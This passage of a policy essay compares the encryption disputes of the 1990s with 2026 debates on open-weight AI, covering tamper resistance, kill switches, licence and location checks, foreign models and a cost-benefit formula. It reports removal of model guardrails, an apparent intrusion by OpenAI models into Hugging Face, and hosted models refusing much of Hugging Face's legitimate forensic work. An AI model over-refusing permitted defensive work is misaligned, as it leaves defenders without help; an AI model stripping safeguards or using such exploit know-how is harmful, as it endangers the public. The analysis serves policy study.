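In the 1990s, the White House wanted controls on encryption and much of Congress wanted to loosen them. In 2026, members of Congress wrote the bills to block dangerous AI models, while the White House exempted open-weight models from its tests. The administration did not consistently favour openness, since it also considered restricting Chinese models, though largely for reasons of trade and rivalry.

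Most of the cryptographers who spoke out opposed key escrow, with Denning the best-known exception. AI researchers have no such consensus. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, for example, while Li opposed it. Clipper's opponents mostly distrusted the government, whereas the groups that support the Kill Switch Act, such as ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, distrust AI companies and want the government to restrain them. Someone could reasonably hold both views, since a government can misuse a master key and a company can release a dangerous product.

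Several technology companies have stayed on the same side. Microsoft complained about the export controls in the 1990s, signed the 2019 letter against GCHQ's silent listener, and signed Nvidia's letter in 2026. Google also signed both letters. It and OpenAI at first abstained from Nvidia's letter, then signed within days. Trahan's draft would have overridden some state laws, but her later bill leaves stronger ones alone. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the new version.

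The companies' interests are more divided than they were over encryption. Export controls cost American software companies business, so the industry had good reason to unite against them. AT&T got a government order for its Clipper phones, but few other companies stood to gain from key escrow. A restriction on open weights would help American companies that sell hosted models, because it would remove cheap competitors. It would hurt Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run their own models, and cloud companies that rent out computers for the same purpose. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition between companies hosting the same open model pushes the price towards the cost of computing, which helps customers but makes it harder for a company to recover the cost of training.

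But commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed the letter. Google and OpenAI signed it, though they would also gain from restrictions on their open-weight rivals. They had little to lose by signing, since it did not oblige them to publish their best models, and staying out had brought bad publicity. Mandatory testing would also benefit large companies, which can pay for audits more easily than small ones, and auditors, who would have guaranteed customers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act anticipated the problem with auditors by requiring an annual report on whether they were still independent of the companies they audited.

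AT&T's encrypting telephone in 1992 and Kimi K3 in 2026 were new products that alarmed officials before anyone had shown that either had caused much harm. The San Bernardino attack was a different kind of trigger, because investigators had a locked phone and wanted a way into it. The OpenAI incident likewise matched the Kill Switch Act fairly well, but it provided little support for restricting open weights. A serious attack using an open model with its safeguards removed would probably change that, and Congress already has bills it could adapt within days.

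## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 forecast of threats from AI, listed four similarities between AI and encryption. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The forecast suggested that governments might try to control AI as they had controlled encryption, and it treated export controls on cryptography as a warning.

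The first similarity has since weakened. People can run small models on ordinary computers, but training the strongest ones takes large numbers of specialised chips.

### What people have argued

*America Should Out-Open China*, an essay from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, makes the comparison most directly. It argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose the Clipper chip when they could get strong encryption elsewhere, and it calls safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire". Coin Center accepts that open AI will help criminals as well as dissidents, and wants governments to punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance. That is a reasonable approach to fraud, but punishing someone who used AI to start a pandemic would not undo the harm.

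*The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, draws the same lesson from the June 2026 export order to Anthropic, because attackers do not apply for export licences. It concedes that a hosted model has a chokepoint, which published mathematics never had. Published models also lack one, so the comparison fits open weights better than the case Corgea was writing about.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) agrees that open weights revive the problem of controlling software that people can copy for almost nothing. It adds that experts can move abroad and take their knowledge with them.

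*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Nvidia published in July 2026 and that is cited here from Microsoft's site, opens with a different precedent, the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet. This precedent helps the letter's economic case but is less useful on safety, because nobody worried that a free web server would help someone make a virus.

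The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Galligan's *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* reverses the encryption comparison by likening the removal of a model's guardrails to putting a backdoor in a cipher. An unrestricted Claude built for one department could be stolen, and other agencies and governments would ask for the same exception. The comparison works well for a hosted model, because one company can guard the only copy, but anyone can make an unrestricted version of an open-weight model.

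The government in Galligan's example wants to remove a protection, whereas a safeguard mandate would require one. Someone who opposes backdoors could therefore consistently support or oppose a safeguard mandate.

### A secret key and a measurable cost

The cryptographers' main objection to key escrow is that an escrow key works for whoever has it, and no designer can make it work only for honest police officers.

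Tamper resistance depends on how much money, data and skill an attacker needs to change the model, not on keeping a secret, since everyone has the file. Researchers can measure these requirements, and better methods can raise them. TamperBench's finding that every model it tested could be tampered with is therefore evidence about current methods, and the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* had already resisted tampering much better than earlier defences.

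In this respect tamper resistance is more like the length of an encryption key than like escrow. Going from 56 bits to 128 costs the user almost nothing and multiplies an attacker's work by

2^72 ≈ 4.7 × 10^21

Encryption gives developers a mathematical reason to expect that attackers will fall hopelessly behind. Nobody has found anything comparable for safeguards in model weights, though developers can hope for steady improvement.

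Attacks also become cheaper over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that the cost of AI hardware falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $340,000 in three years, even if nobody improved the method. A messaging company could respond by updating its software to use longer keys, but a model developer can't change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

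There is no mathematical proof that escrow must fail either, and some companies already have to guard keys that many people depend on, such as the Apple signing key that every iPhone relies on. Escrow and model safeguards differ more in what happens when they fail. A stolen escrow key exposes people who would have been safer without escrow, while removing a model's safeguard mostly leaves the public no worse off than if the model had never had one. The exception is a model that its developer released only because it trusted the safeguard to hold.

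### The cost to defenders

Even a safeguard that works hinders people who have good reasons to ask for what the model refuses. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside Hugging Face.

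A later Hugging Face report identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had refused "a large part" of the work, though apparently not all of it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the guardrails treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one.

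Some accounts gave the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a more dramatic role than Hugging Face did. Forlini (2026) reported in an earlier article, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that the company had used the model to detect the attack. According to Hugging Face, it used GLM-5.2 for the forensic analysis, and another AI system, whose model it does not name, had helped to detect the attack.

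David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, concluded that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", though his business depends on open models. In a more cautious written statement, the company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

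No law required those refusals, and they came from hosted models, so the incident is only indirect evidence about a safeguard mandate. Still, GLM-5.2 was useful because it would do the work that the hosted models refused, and a mandated safeguard could have prevented that. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

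A prepared security team could have removed ordinary refusal training in advance if Z.ai had added it. But if Z.ai had found a way to keep hacking skill out of the weights, neither the team nor a criminal could easily have restored it. Better safeguards therefore hinder defenders more, unless defenders can get the ability another way.

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm whose work includes authorised security testing, has a practical interest in this. Its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) says that hosted models regularly refuse such work even when the tester has written permission, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do it. The firm would prefer tiered access, in which professionals get a less restricted model and are accountable for how they use it. A provider could offer that model on its own servers, but customers would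 still have to send their data to the provider.

Safeguards probably hinder less legitimate work in biology than in software security. Far fewer people need help with dangerous viruses than with software flaws, and most of them work in laboratories that a developer can check.

### Designs that would bring back the escrow problem

A safeguard inside the weights works without contacting anyone. Lawmakers might want more control and could require each copy of a model, or the chip it runs on, to accept commands from a central authority or report to it, which would give attackers something worth stealing.

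Remote shutdown would make every copy of a model stop when it received a signed command. Whoever held the signing key could shut down a criminal's copy, but a thief or hostile government that obtained the key could also shut down a hospital's. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes this argument about chips, using Clipper as its example. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips, but it is right that such a control creates a single point of failure.

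Nvidia's use of history is less accurate. It says that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with Clipper's software. But Blaze's attack showed how users could keep the police out, not how a stranger could listen in, so it is better evidence that people can defeat built-in controls than that such controls endanger users. The loss of forward secrecy would have been a better example of that danger.

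A licence check would stop the model from running unless a server regularly renewed its permission. Open-weight users would then risk losing access, as customers of hosted models do. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that these businesses had no contractual remedy.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare that dependence to satellite navigation. For years the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars building or reviving their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies. Foreign customers might respond similarly to a licence server, by choosing models without one.

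Usage reporting is the safeguard most like key escrow, because it would reveal what people wrote. If GLM-5.2 had sent its prompts to a central database, Hugging Face's stolen credentials would have ended up there. Salt Typhoon showed that spies look for such collections. A stolen shutdown key or compromised licence server could interrupt people's work but would not by itself reveal their past conversations.

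*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes several hardware controls of this kind, intended to let models remain widely available. Chips would keep verifiable records of training runs, limit the computing available to unapproved programs, and perhaps work only in certain places. Whether these controls would be safe depends on who could approve programs and what would happen if someone impersonated the approver.

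A central check can be much less intrusive. The Chip Security Act is an American bill that would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips are where they are supposed to be. Critics have called it a second Clipper chip. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes one way to comply. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which gives the chip's position to within about 50 miles. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a reply from a distant chip arrive faster than the signal travels.

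The fund lists three differences from Clipper: the check needs only a software update, it can't read what the chip is working on, and companies would run it openly rather than the government in secret. The second difference matters most, because someone who took over the check would learn where a chip was and little else. Whether a mechanism uses new hardware matters less, since key escrow in software had the same dangers as Clipper. But a location check only helps limit who can train a powerful model, and does nothing to keep the safeguards on a model that someone has already published.

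### Small teams and scarce chips

Phil Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP without a large company behind him, and researchers later counted hundreds of foreign encryption products. Far fewer organisations can make a leading AI model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

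Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Over three years, that multiplies the cost by 8 to 43. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant American models last year, 35 Chinese ones, and one each from France and Britain.

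A government trying to prevent circumvention of a safeguard mandate would therefore have far fewer developers to deal with than in the 1990s. Mishcon de Reya considers regulating computing power, rather than software, the only realistic option. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's processors in about seven months.

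One capable developer outside the rules is enough to undermine them, because everyone can download the models it publishes. A treaty that covered nine of the ten best developers would do little if the tenth gave away an equally good model.

The size of the problem depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers usually estimate this by finding when closed models first reached the score that an open model has now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates from that research group, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the gap on 3 December:

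| Estimate | Ability measured | Open models | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January, on average | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |

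All the models named here except the last are Chinese. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, in October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

These estimates compare models that companies have released. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal OpenAI prototype, so open models are further behind the best that closed developers have built. Open models can also be only a short time behind and still do much worse on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test in July, in which Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company's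 network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their outer safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

By Raschka's measure, the leading American open model trails the leading Chinese one by 84 days. An American mandate on open weights would therefore apply mainly to models that a well-informed attacker has little reason to choose. In the 1990s, American software dominated the world market, so American rules at least covered what most people used.

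The lag between closed and open-weight models has no real equivalent in the encryption disputes, because foreign encryption products were already about as good as American ones. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about models that might themselves become dangerous, since a lag of about six months would give people time to warn others and prepare.

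That time is valuable only if defenders can use it, and even repairing software can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Attackers with another model to choose

A simple formula can show how much a foreign model matters:

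harm avoided = N × c × s × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, c is the share of attackers who would use a covered model, s is the share of those attackers that the safeguard stops, and H is the average harm per attempt. An attacker who switches to another model after a refusal doesn't count towards c.

H should include only the harm that the model adds. Stopping the model from helping an attacker prevents no harm if the attacker could have done the same damage with a search engine. ComplexDiscovery traces this idea, known as marginal risk, to a Stanford policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani.

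Suppose that 10,000 attempts to hack small businesses cause an average of $5,000 of added harm each. Without an equivalent foreign model, 80% of the attackers would use a covered one, and a durable safeguard would stop half of them:

10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $20 million

If an equally good foreign model is available, perhaps only 10% would stay with the covered model, out of habit or ignorance. The table also includes a weak safeguard, which stops only 5% because someone has removed it and shared the modified model. The last row covers ten hypothetical attempts to make a biological weapon, each with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, or an average of 1,000 deaths per attempt. All these numbers are invented.

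| Case | No equivalent foreign model (c = 80%) | Equivalent foreign model (c = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, durable safeguard (s = 50%) | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| Hacking, weak safeguard (s = 5%) | $2 million | $250,000 |
| Biological weapon, durable safeguard (s = 50%) | 4,000 expected deaths | 500 expected deaths |

The foreign model removes seven-eighths of the benefit in every row. It could also change whether the mandate is worth having. If refusals cost security teams $4 million a year, the durable safeguard produces a net gain of $16 million without the foreign model, but a net loss of $1.5 million with it. Defenders can switch models too, as Hugging Face did. If switching halved their costs, the net loss would become a net gain of $500,000. Teams whose employers or customers forbid Chinese models could not switch.

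A lead in time preserves part of the benefit. If the covered model were four months ahead of any foreign equivalent, the first year's figure for hacking would be

$20 million × 4/12 + $2.5 million × 8/12 ≈ $8.3 million

An American developer would have to publish the world's best open model for this to apply, and at present none does.

Refusal training may be a weak safeguard in practice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of versions of open models with the guardrails removed are already available on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. They still think it is too early to give up on tamper resistance, and want developers to invest much more in it.

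The formula is too optimistic in treating all attackers as equally dangerous. A safeguard is most likely to stop people with little skill, who would probably have failed anyway. Their attempts cause less harm than average, so stopping half the attackers could prevent much less than half the damage.

### When one success is enough

Expected deaths are also a poor guide to what people would experience. In the biological example, the ten attempts together have about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The durable safeguard lowers this to 0.6% if no foreign model is available, but only to 0.95% if one is. In most years nobody would notice a difference, but even the smaller reduction could justify considerable inconvenience to virologists.

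The encryption disputes differ in a major way, because a wiretap law that works against only half of all suspects is still quite useful. When a criminal avoids a wiretap, investigators lose evidence in that case but can still tap the next suspect's phone. A model safeguard that stops half of the people trying to start a pandemic, however, might miss the one who would succeed.

Severity also affects how well defenders can adapt. Mishcon de Reya recommends following cryptographers, who assume that an attacker knows their algorithm and design the system to be secure anyway. Companies can apply much of this approach to hacking by fixing software flaws and limiting what an intruder can reach. People can't become immune to a new pathogen as quickly, although screening orders for synthetic DNA would add an obstacle that doesn't depend on the model's safeguards.

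A shared danger could make foreign availability less of a problem than it was for encryption. A Chinese developer might gain customers from American restrictions, as German and Irish encryption companies did, but a pandemic that began with its model could reach China too. Hedlin suggests that the United States could share methods for safer open-weight models with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two governments would agree more easily if both countries made leading open models, because each would then be restricting its own developers.

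Copy protection on films is in some ways a better comparison than encryption. A DVD player has to decrypt the film for its owner while stopping the owner from copying it, much as an open-weight model with safeguards has to work for a user while blocking some of what that user wants to do. In 1999 programmers published software that defeated the DVD system, and after that people without any skill could copy films. Likewise, once someone shares a model with its safeguards removed, other people can use it without knowing how to remove them. Film companies could tolerate a good deal of piracy and still make money, because most customers preferred to pay for something convenient. A government worried about biological weapons can't tolerate failure so easily. But a developer can leave most of virology out of a model and still make it useful to nearly everyone. Film companies had no similar option,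 because a DVD has to contain the whole film.
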